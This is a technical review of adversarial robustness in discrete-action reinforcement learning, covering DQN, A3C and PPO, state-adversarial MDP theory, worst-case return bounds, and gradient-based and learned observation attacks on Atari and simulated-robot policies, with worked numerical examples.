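# Adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning policies with discrete actions

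## How a discrete-action policy chooses, and how a perturbed observation misleads it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. In many tasks, the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, such as pushing a video game joystick up, pushing it down, or leaving it alone. By contrast, the torque on a robot's joint can take any value in a range. Many policies today are neural networks, and a very small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output completely. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. A policy is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps acting well under such changes.

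An observation perturbation changes the policy's input but not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. An error in the reading does not move the car, but the plan starts from the wrong place, so the car can hit a wall. Attackers can also use hostile opponents, replace actions, change the dynamics or poison training data. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) surveys several of these attacks, but the subject here is only perturbed observations.

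### States, rewards and values

Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, a number r (the reward) comes back, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This arrangement is a Markov decision process. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. The return is the discounted sum of everything still to come:

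$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Both the environment and the policy may involve chance, so value functions use the average return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy picks the first action as well. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

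In an Atari game, the policy receives images of the screen rather than the true state, which is stored in the emulator's memory. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) converts each colour frame to a grey-scale image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four, because a single screen does not reveal the whole situation. The formulas below follow the usual convention of treating such an input as if it were the state s.

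### From scores to an action

A network for discrete actions ends in one number per action. Take a policy with three actions whose network returns the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for some observation. If these are raw scores on their way to becoming probabilities, they are logits, and the softmax function does the conversion. It exponentiates each logit z and divides by the total:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

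Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. They depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits does not change the probabilities, and a gap of 1.0 always makes the action with the higher logit 2.72 times as likely as the other.

A categorical policy outputs a probability for each action, and the agent can sample from these probabilities. A greedy policy always takes the highest-scoring action. The same network can be used both ways. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let two of their three kinds of agent sample during training and made them greedy for evaluation. The two modes respond differently to the same perturbation, so it matters which one was used to measure a robustness figure.

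### What DQN, A3C and PPO learn

Three training algorithms recur throughout this literature. They differ in what the final scores mean.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in their Atari paper, outputs an estimated Q-value for each action and acts greedily on these estimates, apart from some random exploration during training. The training signal is the squared temporal-difference error, the gap between the current estimate and a slightly better-informed one:

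$$L_{\text{DQN}} = \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big)^2$$

Suppose the network estimates an action's value at 10.5, the action brings a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is 10.9, the error is 0.4 and the squared-error loss is 0.16. An older copy of the network supplies the target, so the target stays fixed while the current network's weights change.

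Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed A3C, the asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Its network has two outputs, a softmax policy π and an estimate of V. After a few steps of play the algorithm adds up the rewards it collected and the estimated value of the state it reached, subtracts the estimated value of the state it started from, and so obtains an estimate of the advantage. The loss, for one sampled action, is

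$$L_{\text{A3C}} = A^2 - A \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta H(\pi)$$

The first term trains the value estimate. The middle term, the advantage-weighted log-probability, trains the policy. A positive advantage makes the sampled action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the running example with an advantage of +1, this term is 0.408 if the agent sampled the first action and 2.408 if it sampled the third. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0.83 in the example, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely actions. The entropy term has a small weight β and discourages the policy from settling on one action too early.

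Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also has a policy and a value estimate, but it makes several passes over the same batch of experience, which can push the policy too far from the one that gathered the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore work with the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one, and clip it:

$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\eta, 1+\eta)\,A\big)$$

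"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests η = 0.2, the best of three clipping widths tested on seven simulated robotics tasks. If the old policy gave the first action a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives it 0.665, then ρ = 1.33. With an advantage of +1, the loss is −1.2, and raising the probability further does not reduce it. With an advantage of −1, the loss is 1.33, with no clipping. Clipping therefore ignores the part of a change beyond the limit when it would lower the loss, but counts it when it would raise the loss. Implementations usually add value and entropy terms like those of A3C.

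This clipping compares the policies before and after an update at the same observation. It limits the incentive to change the ratio between their action probabilities but does not bound the ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. An attacker exploits the difference between one policy's outputs at two neighbouring observations. Plain PPO does not constrain this difference, according to *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), so clipping is not a form of robustness to these attacks. The DQN and A3C losses have no term that constrains it either. All three losses evaluate the network only at observations that came up during play.

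### How small a perturbation is

Write the perturbed observation as s + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that an attacker may make to any single coordinate of the input:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

An attack budget in the ℓ∞ norm limits how much each pixel can change. A grey-scale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and preprocessing commonly divides by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. A budget of 1/255, about 0.0039, is then one grey level. In an 84 by 84 frame, the attacker can make each of the 7,056 pixels one level lighter or darker, or leave it unchanged, and a person would see no difference.

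Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across pixels. Suppose the gap between the first two scores in the running example were a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixels, with weights averaging 0.04 in size. An attacker who moves every pixel by 1/255 in the unfavourable direction shifts the gap by 0.04 × 7,056 / 255, or about 1.1, which is enough to reverse the gap of 1.0. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, which is why a policy can tolerate a grainy picture and still fail under this attack. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over such small changes, and attackers use the network's gradient to find the unfavourable direction.

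The budget is a narrow convention. It excludes dimming the whole screen by ten grey levels, though that might not bother a person either. Oikarinen and colleagues describe brightness and contrast changes as more realistic for robots and cars that steer by camera, but leave them to future work.

### What is special about discrete actions

Suppose a perturbation lowers the first logit in the running example and raises the second by the same amount. If that amount is 0.49, the logits become 1.51 and 1.49, and a greedy policy still takes the first action. If it is 0.51, they become 1.49 and 1.51, and the policy takes the second action. Zhang and colleagues measure this change with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For a greedy policy, the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes.

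A policy that samples its actions changes gradually. Between the same two points, its probability of taking the first action falls only from 0.454 to 0.445. But smaller perturbations also affect it, and by the time the greedy policy switches actions, the sampling policy's probability of taking the second action has already risen from 0.245 to about 0.45. Neither policy is safer in general, because the greedy policy ignores any perturbation too small to make the second action more probable than the first, but switches completely once a perturbation is large enough to do so.

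The harm done by a changed action varies widely. Swapping one action for an equally good one does no harm, and Oikarinen and colleagues even saw some scores rise slightly under attack, presumably because the original action had not been the best one. But a single swap can also be ruinous, because an agent's next state depends on what it just did, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations therefore compound along the trajectory. In Pong, a paddle that moves the wrong way as the ball arrives loses the point, and no later decision can undo that loss.

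### The 2017 discovery, and the damage in numbers

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to show that adversarial examples work against trained policies at test time. They tested three training algorithms (DQN, A3C and TRPO, the predecessor of PPO) on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For each combination, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They then perturbed the observations with a one-step gradient attack and averaged the score over ten games. Every combination was vulnerable, and in many cases a perturbation budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were affected most, particularly on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

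A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so converting the perturbed frame back to an ordinary 8-bit image removes the perturbation. That makes the result more striking but less practical, since the attacker must alter the scaled numbers after the image has left the screen or camera. Huang and colleagues also tried a budget that caps the total change, which lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. With four stacked frames, the total that corresponds to 0.001 is enough to turn about 28 pixel values from black to white. On Pong, the most effective use of this budget was to paint a fake ball below the real one. These sparse attacks lowered scores the most, but anyone looking at the screen could have seen them.

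In the same year, Kos and Song mapped which action a Pong policy takes as its input moves away from the original frame (*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, 2017). They found that small steps can change the action drastically. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Huang and colleagues' finding with prompting the many attacks and defences that followed.

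Later experiments mostly use a budget of 1/255, which is large enough to remain after conversion to an 8-bit image, and a stronger attack that takes ten gradient steps instead of the single step used in 2017. Under this attack, the score of Zhang and colleagues' standard DQN fell from +21 (winning every point) to −21 (losing every point) on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist. Oikarinen and colleagues took their standard DQN from that work, so their results for it are more a second measurement of the same policy than an independent replication, but they also tested their own A3C policy and larger budgets. Neither the DQN nor the A3C policy had any robust training, and both played greedily.

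| Game | Policy | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.85 |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.85 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115.0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |

PPO seems closer to A3C. On Fruitbot, a game from the ProcGen benchmark of computer-generated levels, an ordinary PPO policy scored 30.2 on its training levels without an attack, 25.7 under an attack of size 1/255, and 8.8 under one of size 5/255.

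Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the A3C policy resisted the attack: its network has max-pooling layers, which damp many small changes, and A3C training involves more randomness, which gives the policy practice in recovering from odd moves. The policy did not sample its actions during play, so sampling cannot explain the result. But a score of 21 under attack shows only that this particular attack failed. They also computed a pessimistic estimate by calculating the possible ranges of the network's outputs and assuming that, at each step, the agent takes the worst-rated action those ranges cannot rule out. By that estimate, the A3C policy scores −21 on Pong at 1/255. Such ranges tend to be far too wide for networks without robust training, so the estimate may be much too low. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so these two results do not show where in that range the policy's true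 worst case falls.

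## How much return a bounded perturbation can cost

A policy's worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any allowed sequence of perturbations can cause. Zhang and colleagues defined it exactly by adding an attacker to the Markov decision process.

### The attacker's problem

The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds to a discounted Markov decision process a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. With a perturbation budget ε, B(s) contains every input within ε of s. At each step the attacker, who knows the policy π, picks an observation ŝ from B(s). The agent draws its action from π(a | ŝ), and the environment transitions from the true state s.

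In two older models, the agent sees the true state, and the uncertainty is in how that state changes. A robust MDP lets the transition probabilities vary, which suits a robot whose mass differs from the simulator's. In a two-player Markov game, the opponent also sees the true state and can change it through its moves.

Now fix the policy and write Ṽ(s) for its worst-case return from state s. Zhang and colleagues show that it satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

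$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The bracket contains the immediate reward R plus the discounted worst-case return from the next state. The two sums average this quantity over the agent's action and the environment's response, and the attacker picks the observation that gives the lowest average.

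Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, but iteration can solve for it. The iteration starts with a guess of 0 for every state. Each sweep then computes the right-hand side for every allowed observation in each state and keeps the lowest result as that state's new guess. The right-hand side multiplies the old guesses by γ, and neither averaging nor taking a minimum can widen the largest gap between two sets of guesses, so each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.99, about 690 sweeps are enough to reduce it by a factor of a thousand.

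Against a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the observations it shows the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the attacker gains nothing from randomness or memory.

The procedure requires a list of all states and observations, so it can't be used for Atari. Four stacked frames contain 28,224 pixel values, and if each can change by at most one grey level, a single state can produce up to 3^28,224 observations.

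### An optimal policy that earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues use an environment with three states in a ring and two actions to show how far the worst-case return can fall. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed transitions for states 2 and 3 contradict its printed rewards, but the rules given here reproduce all its values.) With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can show the agent any of the three states at any time.

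Without an attacker, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two, so it earns a reward of 1 at every step. The attacker shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in either of the other states. The agent then takes the wrong action in every state and never earns any reward.

| Policy | Return without attack, from states 1 / 2 / 3 | Worst-case return, from states 1 / 2 / 3 |
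|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 / 65.9 / 63.4 | 60.7 / 65.9 / 63.4 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions. All six earn 0 under attack, because the attacker can trigger either action by showing a state that the policy maps to it. The attack has no effect on the other two, "always stay" and "always move", or on the coin-flipping policy, because all three choose actions the same way whatever state they are shown.

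In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any stochastic one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this fails in an SA-MDP, since no deterministic policy in this example matches the coin flip from all three states. "Always move" does worse from every state, and "always stay" earns nothing from state 1. However, this result compares policies state by state. If the agent is equally likely to start in any state, "always stay" averages 66.7 and beats the coin flip.

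Randomness helps because the attacker can then choose only among the probability distributions over actions that the policy assigns to the allowed observations. When the policy is deterministic, choosing the observation can amount to choosing the action.

### Why no policy need be best from every state

This example is small enough to solve completely. The attacker can show the agent the same state forever, so that any policy stays with the same probability at every step. Varying that probability by state therefore gives no advantage in the worst case, and the agent only has to choose a single probability.

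A probability of about 0.9 is best for an agent that starts in state 1, where it yields a return of 60.7. An agent that starts in state 2 or 3 does best by always staying, which returns 100 from those states but nothing from state 1. No policy is best from all three states, and Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy in the usual sense. This conflict cannot arise in an ordinary MDP, because the agent sees which state it is in and can choose the best action there. Under attack, it may have to behave the same way in several states that it cannot tell apart.

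One solution is to fix the probability of each starting state and maximise the average worst-case return. With finitely many states and actions, some policy always achieves this maximum. Another solution is to give the agent a memory. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 and can count its steps could move once, then stay there and collect the full 100 without using any observations. Zhang and colleagues leave other definitions of optimality, as well as policies with memory, to later work.

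### A bound from total variation distance

The coin flip loses nothing because its action probabilities do not depend on the observation. If they depend on it only slightly, the loss should be small, and Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. With V(s) as the policy's ordinary value and D_TV as total variation distance,

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

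$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

The proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy in the ordinary MDP. Once the attacker has fixed which ŝ to show in each state, the agent acts in state s according to π(· | ŝ). Zhang and colleagues then bound the difference in value between two policies whose action probabilities are close in every state, using a theorem by Achiam and colleagues from work on constrained policy optimization. The theorem splits the loss into two parts. Different action probabilities change the expected reward at the current step by at most 2 max|R| times the distance between the two action distributions. They also change which states the agent reaches later, and this effect accumulates to at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times max|R| times the distance. Replacing the distance in each state with the largest distance in any state gives the bound.

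With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. Values then lie between −100 and 100, so an attack can lower them by at most 200, and the bound is informative only when the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. In the earlier three-action example, the perturbation that just reaches the greedy policy's switching point moves a sampling policy's probabilities by a distance of about 0.21. If that is the largest distance in any state, the bound allows a loss of about 4,200, more than twenty times the possible maximum.

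The cut-off is close to 1 − γ because at that distance the attacker changes about one action within the agent's effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is about a hundred steps, and a distance of 0.01 means that the attacker changes roughly one action in a hundred. That one change is enough to ruin the return if the mistake is irreversible.

In an environment like that, the bound is fairly tight. Suppose a policy earns 1 at every step, and an attack raises the chance of one disastrous action from 0 to 0.001 per step. Once the agent takes that action, it receives −1 at every step, including the current one. The attack lowers the expected return by 18.2, and the bound is 19.8. A much tighter bound would need information about the environment, such as how much a wrong action reduces the return and whether the agent can recover from it.

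The constant in the bound is slightly too small. In the same example, if the chance of disaster is one in a million, the loss is 0.0200, but the bound is 0.0198. The immediate loss of reward can recur at every step, so the first part of the proof needs a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With that factor, α becomes 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)². At this discount factor, the correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000, which makes no practical difference.

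For a greedy policy the distance is either 0 or 1. If no allowed perturbation changes the top action in any state, the bound on the loss is correctly zero, but this is clear without the theorem, because an attacker who cannot change any action cannot change the return. If a perturbation changes the top action in even one state, the bound is 19,802, even if the agent never visits that state or the two actions are equally good there.

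The bound also limits only the gap between the ordinary and the worst-case return. The policy "always stay" has a distance of zero, so an attacker cannot lower its return, but it earns nothing from state 1 with or without an attack. Zhang and colleagues use the bound mainly as a reason to keep the distance small during training. A training method that does this must also keep the ordinary return high.

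### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

The attacker in the three-state example can pass off any state as any other. Changing each pixel by one grey level cannot make a high ball in Pong look like a low one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, build their reply on this difference. Let Q* be the Q-values of the best policy in the ordinary MDP. Their "consistency assumption of policy" requires that no allowed perturbation changes which action is best:

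$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat s \in B(s)$$

Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy, meaning that it has the highest worst-case return from every state. The attacker cannot change this policy's actions, so the policy keeps its full ordinary value. No other policy can do better under attack, because an attacked policy is still a policy in the ordinary MDP, where Q* already gives the maximum return. A policy can therefore be robust without performing any worse when there is no attack.

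*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version, builds the condition into the model. In its intrinsic SA-MDP, the attacker may use only those perturbations in B(s) that leave the best action unchanged. The existence result is the same, but it now depends on a restriction on the attacker instead of an assumption about the task. Real attackers are not restricted this way, so the result is useful only where the restriction excludes very few perturbations.

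The 2024 condition is demanding if it must hold for every state. Suppose the states form one continuous range, like the positions of a car on a road. Steps smaller than ε then connect any two states, so if the best action never changes within a step, it is the same along the whole road. A task where the best action varies can therefore meet the condition only if states with different best actions are more than ε apart.

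Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare. They prove that every exception lies within ε of a state where two actions are equally good or where Q* jumps. If braking is best in one position and accelerating is best in another, the two actions must be equally good somewhere in between, unless Q* jumps. They estimate the volume of the exceptional states at around ε^d, where d is the number of input dimensions, which would be extremely small for an image.

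The proof of that estimate covers only a continuous Q* with finitely many ties. For larger sets of ties, the paper only remarks that the set is practically empty in complex tasks. But ties between two actions usually form a boundary surface, and the volume within ε of a fixed surface shrinks in proportion to ε, not ε^d. High dimension can even make exceptions common. If the best action depends on whether the average of 28,224 pixel values is above or below one half, a change of 1/255 per pixel is enough to move the average across one half for about 98% of uniformly random inputs. Game frames are not random noise, so this example does not show how common exceptions are in Atari, but it shows that a large d alone does not make them rare.

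The empirical evidence is also thin. It includes example frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which, according to Li and colleagues, the best action is the same before and after the perturbation. Viewers have to judge this by eye, because nobody has computed Q* for these games. Li and colleagues also report that CAR-DQN, their own robustly trained agent, scores nearly the same on four games with and without a ten-step gradient attack, but this shows only that one kind of agent withstands one attack.

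A better argument supports their conclusion for Atari. Moving the ball in Pong by one pixel changes some grey values by far more than two levels, so a frame perturbed by one level cannot be confused with a genuine frame that shows the ball somewhere else. An agent that replaced each input with the nearest genuine frame would undo the attack. On this reasoning, the standard DQN's drop from +21 to −21 is a fault of the trained network, not a limit set by the game. The argument doesn't apply to a car with a GPS error of several metres, because two positions that require different turns can produce the same reading, and no amount of training can distinguish them from that reading alone.

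The three-state example violates the condition in every state. The intrinsic SA-MDP would let the attacker swap only states 2 and 3, which has no effect because the best action is the same in both. Li and colleagues thus exclude the example without refuting it, and their volume argument does not apply to three isolated points. The example also shows how small errors add up. In each state, the wrong action has a Q* of 99 and the right one 100, so a single mistake reduces the return by 1. The attacker forces a mistake at every step, and the agent loses the full 100.

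A smooth Q* limits this kind of damage even where the condition fails. Suppose no allowed perturbation changes any action's Q* by more than c. An agent that acts greedily on Q* at the perturbed observation then picks an action at most 2c worse than the best, and its total loss is at most 2c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it loses at most 2 points of return. Exceptions near a smooth tie may therefore be common and still reduce return only slightly. The exceptions that reduce it most occur where Q* changes sharply within the perturbation budget, for example at the edge of a cliff.

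DQN agents are trained towards the ordinary optimal policy, so if that policy is robust, their failure needs explaining. Li and colleagues point to the way training measures error. A learned Q-function can be very close to Q* on average and still be wrong in narrow spikes. For example, suppose the states form a line from 0 to 1, the attacker's budget is 0.01, and there is a spike one millionth wide every 0.02. The fifty spikes cover only 0.005% of the line, so an agent without an attacker almost never meets one, but every state has a spike within the attacker's reach. Li and colleagues prove that such a Q-function exists for a task they construct, however small the average error, but they do not show that ordinary training produces one. If the largest error is small, rather than just the average, the vulnerable states in their task shrink to a strip about 2ε wide around the tie.

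## Finding a harmful perturbation

Nobody can compute the worst-case return of an Atari policy exactly, but a defender can search for perturbations that greatly reduce its return. The policy's expected return under the perturbations found is an upper bound on its worst-case return, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Defenders use these searches to test finished policies, and some training methods use them to generate difficult observations. In the testing library of Mohan and colleagues, an attack is a module between the environment and the policy, and users can swap it without changing either. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below use the network's weights, which a defender testing their own policy has.

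### Following the gradient

The one-step attack from the 2017 experiments is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from a*, the action with the highest score at the true observation, and uses the cross-entropy loss L(ŝ) = −log π(a* | ŝ), which grows as a* becomes less likely. In the running example, with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the loss without an attack is −log 0.665 = 0.408. FGSM computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

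$$\hat s = s + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. The gradient also shows which actions the attack promotes. With z_b as the logit of action b,

$$\nabla_{\hat s} L = \sum_{b \ne a^*} \pi(b \mid \hat s)\,\nabla_{\hat s}\,(z_b - z_{a^*})$$

Each term points in the direction that closes the gap between a* and one rival action, weighted by the rival's probability. The weights in the example are 0.245 for the second action and 0.090 for the third, so the attack mainly promotes the second. A DQN has no action probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues treat its Q-values as logits.

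Real networks bend, and the best direction at the start may be wrong halfway to the edge of the allowed set. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack therefore takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$s^{k+1} = s^k + \frac{\epsilon}{K}\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k} L(s^k)\big), \qquad s^0 = s$$

Zhang and colleagues use K = 10 in their main Atari tests, and Mohan and colleagues' library uses it by default. Ten steps of ε/10 cannot exceed the budget, so this version only has to keep pixel values within their valid range. The small steps also limit the search. If a pixel's gradient changes sign for just one of the ten steps, the pixel ends up 0.8ε from its starting value instead of the full ε. Other versions take larger steps and bring any pixel that moves more than ε back to that limit, or start from a random point in the allowed set.

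Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack for fifty steps instead of ten on their most robust DQN agents, and no average score fell by more than about a further 0.1%. A different kind of attack might still do more harm.

### A different action or a worse one

These attacks are untargeted, meaning that any change of action counts as a success, even a harmless one. Suppose the true Q-values of the three actions in the running example are 10, 10 and 4. An untargeted attack succeeds if it switches a greedy policy from the first action to the second, but the agent's expected return stays the same. Switching to the third action would reduce it by 6.

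A targeted attack picks an action a† and lowers −log π(a† | ŝ) instead. The natural target is the action with the lowest Q-value, but it may be harder to make the policy choose that action. In the example, the third action's logit is 2.0 below the first's, twice the gap for the second action. If both gaps are equally sensitive to pixel changes, the targeted attack needs a perturbation twice as large as the one needed to switch the policy to the second action.

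For a policy that samples its actions, the attacker can lower the expected Q-value directly:

$$J(\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,Q(s, a)$$

In the example, J starts at 9.46. Its gradient with respect to the three logits is 0.36, 0.13 and −0.49, so an attack can reduce J by lowering the first two logits and raising the third.

The formula evaluates Q at the true state s because the agent will act in that state. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues took this gradient at the perturbed state, and that correcting it made the attack more successful. PPO normally learns only V, and lowering V(ŝ) is a poor substitute because it finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, which may not lead the agent to choose a bad action.

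The attacker can instead train a separate Q-function for the fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues did this for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with continuous actions. An ordinary PPO policy scored 3,168 without an attack, 2,915 with random noise, 1,799 under the attack on V and 779 under the attack using the new Q-function. They also required the new Q-function to change little when the action changed slightly, which has no direct equivalent for discrete actions.

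The targeted attack can choose the wrong action even with an exact Q-function, because Q-values measure the return when the policy acts undisturbed after the current step. Suppose an agent on a cliff path can walk on for a return of 10, stop and end the episode with a return of 8, or step towards the edge. Stepping towards the edge has a Q-value of 9.9, because an undisturbed agent would step straight back. The targeted attack therefore makes the agent stop, which has the lowest Q-value. An attacker who also controls the next observation can send the agent towards the edge and then over it, for a return of 0. In the Bellman equation for the worst-case return, the targeted attack uses the ordinary value V of the next state instead of the worst-case value Ṽ.

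### Maximising the change in probabilities

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues needs no Q-function. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They write it out only for continuous actions, but for a categorical policy it is

$$D_{KL}(\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid \hat s)}$$

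The total variation distance is at most √(D_KL/2), so it must be small when the divergence is small, but a large divergence does not guarantee a large distance or any harm. In the running example, changing the logits to 1.49, 1.51 and 0 switches the greedy action, with a divergence of 0.11 and a distance of 0.22. Lowering the third logit from 0 to −3 and leaving the others unchanged gives a higher divergence of 0.18 but a distance of 0.09. If the Q-values are 10, 10 and 4, the third action is the worst, so making it rarer raises J from 9.46 to 9.97. The attack would still select this change over the first because its divergence is higher.

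An ordinary gradient search cannot start at the true observation. The divergence is never negative and equals 0 there, so that point is a minimum and the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient shows the same thing:

$$\nabla_{\hat s} D_{KL} = \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid \hat s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big]\,\nabla_{\hat s} z_a(\hat s)$$

Every bracket is zero when ŝ = s. FGSM and PGD avoid this problem because their loss compares the policy's probabilities with a distribution that gives one action probability 1, such as (1, 0, 0), which a softmax with finite logits never produces.

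Zhang and colleagues search with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient at each step. The brackets are zero at the start, so the noise alone determines the first step. After that, the brackets are generally nonzero and the gradient can guide the search.

They report results for this attack only on continuous-action robots, where its strength varied. It cut an ordinary PPO policy's score from 5,271 to 1,140 on Humanoid, where random noise did no damage. On Walker2d, it lowered the score only from 4,620 to 4,469, about as much as random noise did. The attack with a separately trained Q-function lowered the Walker2d score to 914.

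### Attacking only at chosen moments

Some attackers perturb only a few observations, which takes less effort and may be harder to notice. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kos and Song's method as attacking when the policy's value estimate exceeds a threshold. Lin and colleagues instead attack when the gap between the agent's best and worst actions is large. An attack could be worthwhile when the Q-values are 10, 10 and 4, a gap of 6, but would gain little at that step if they were 10, 10 and 9.9. In Pong, this rule would tend to trigger attacks when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

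Lin and colleagues also proposed an attack that plans several steps ahead, using a generative model to lure the agent into a chosen state.

Limiting the number of attacked steps cannot lower the worst-case return, because an ideal attacker who may perturb every frame can also leave any frame unchanged. But a cruder attack can do more harm by skipping some frames, since some of the action changes it causes might help the agent.

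### Training an adversary

To plan ahead, an attacker needs an estimate of Ṽ. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the attacker can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to search for it. SA-RL does this directly by training an adversary to output the perturbed observation that the victim policy receives. In the cliff example, the adversary could learn that making the victim step towards the edge brings it a reward one move later.

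Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the adversary's output has as many dimensions as the state, which makes learning slow when the state has many dimensions. For a stack of four Atari frames, the adversary would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step.

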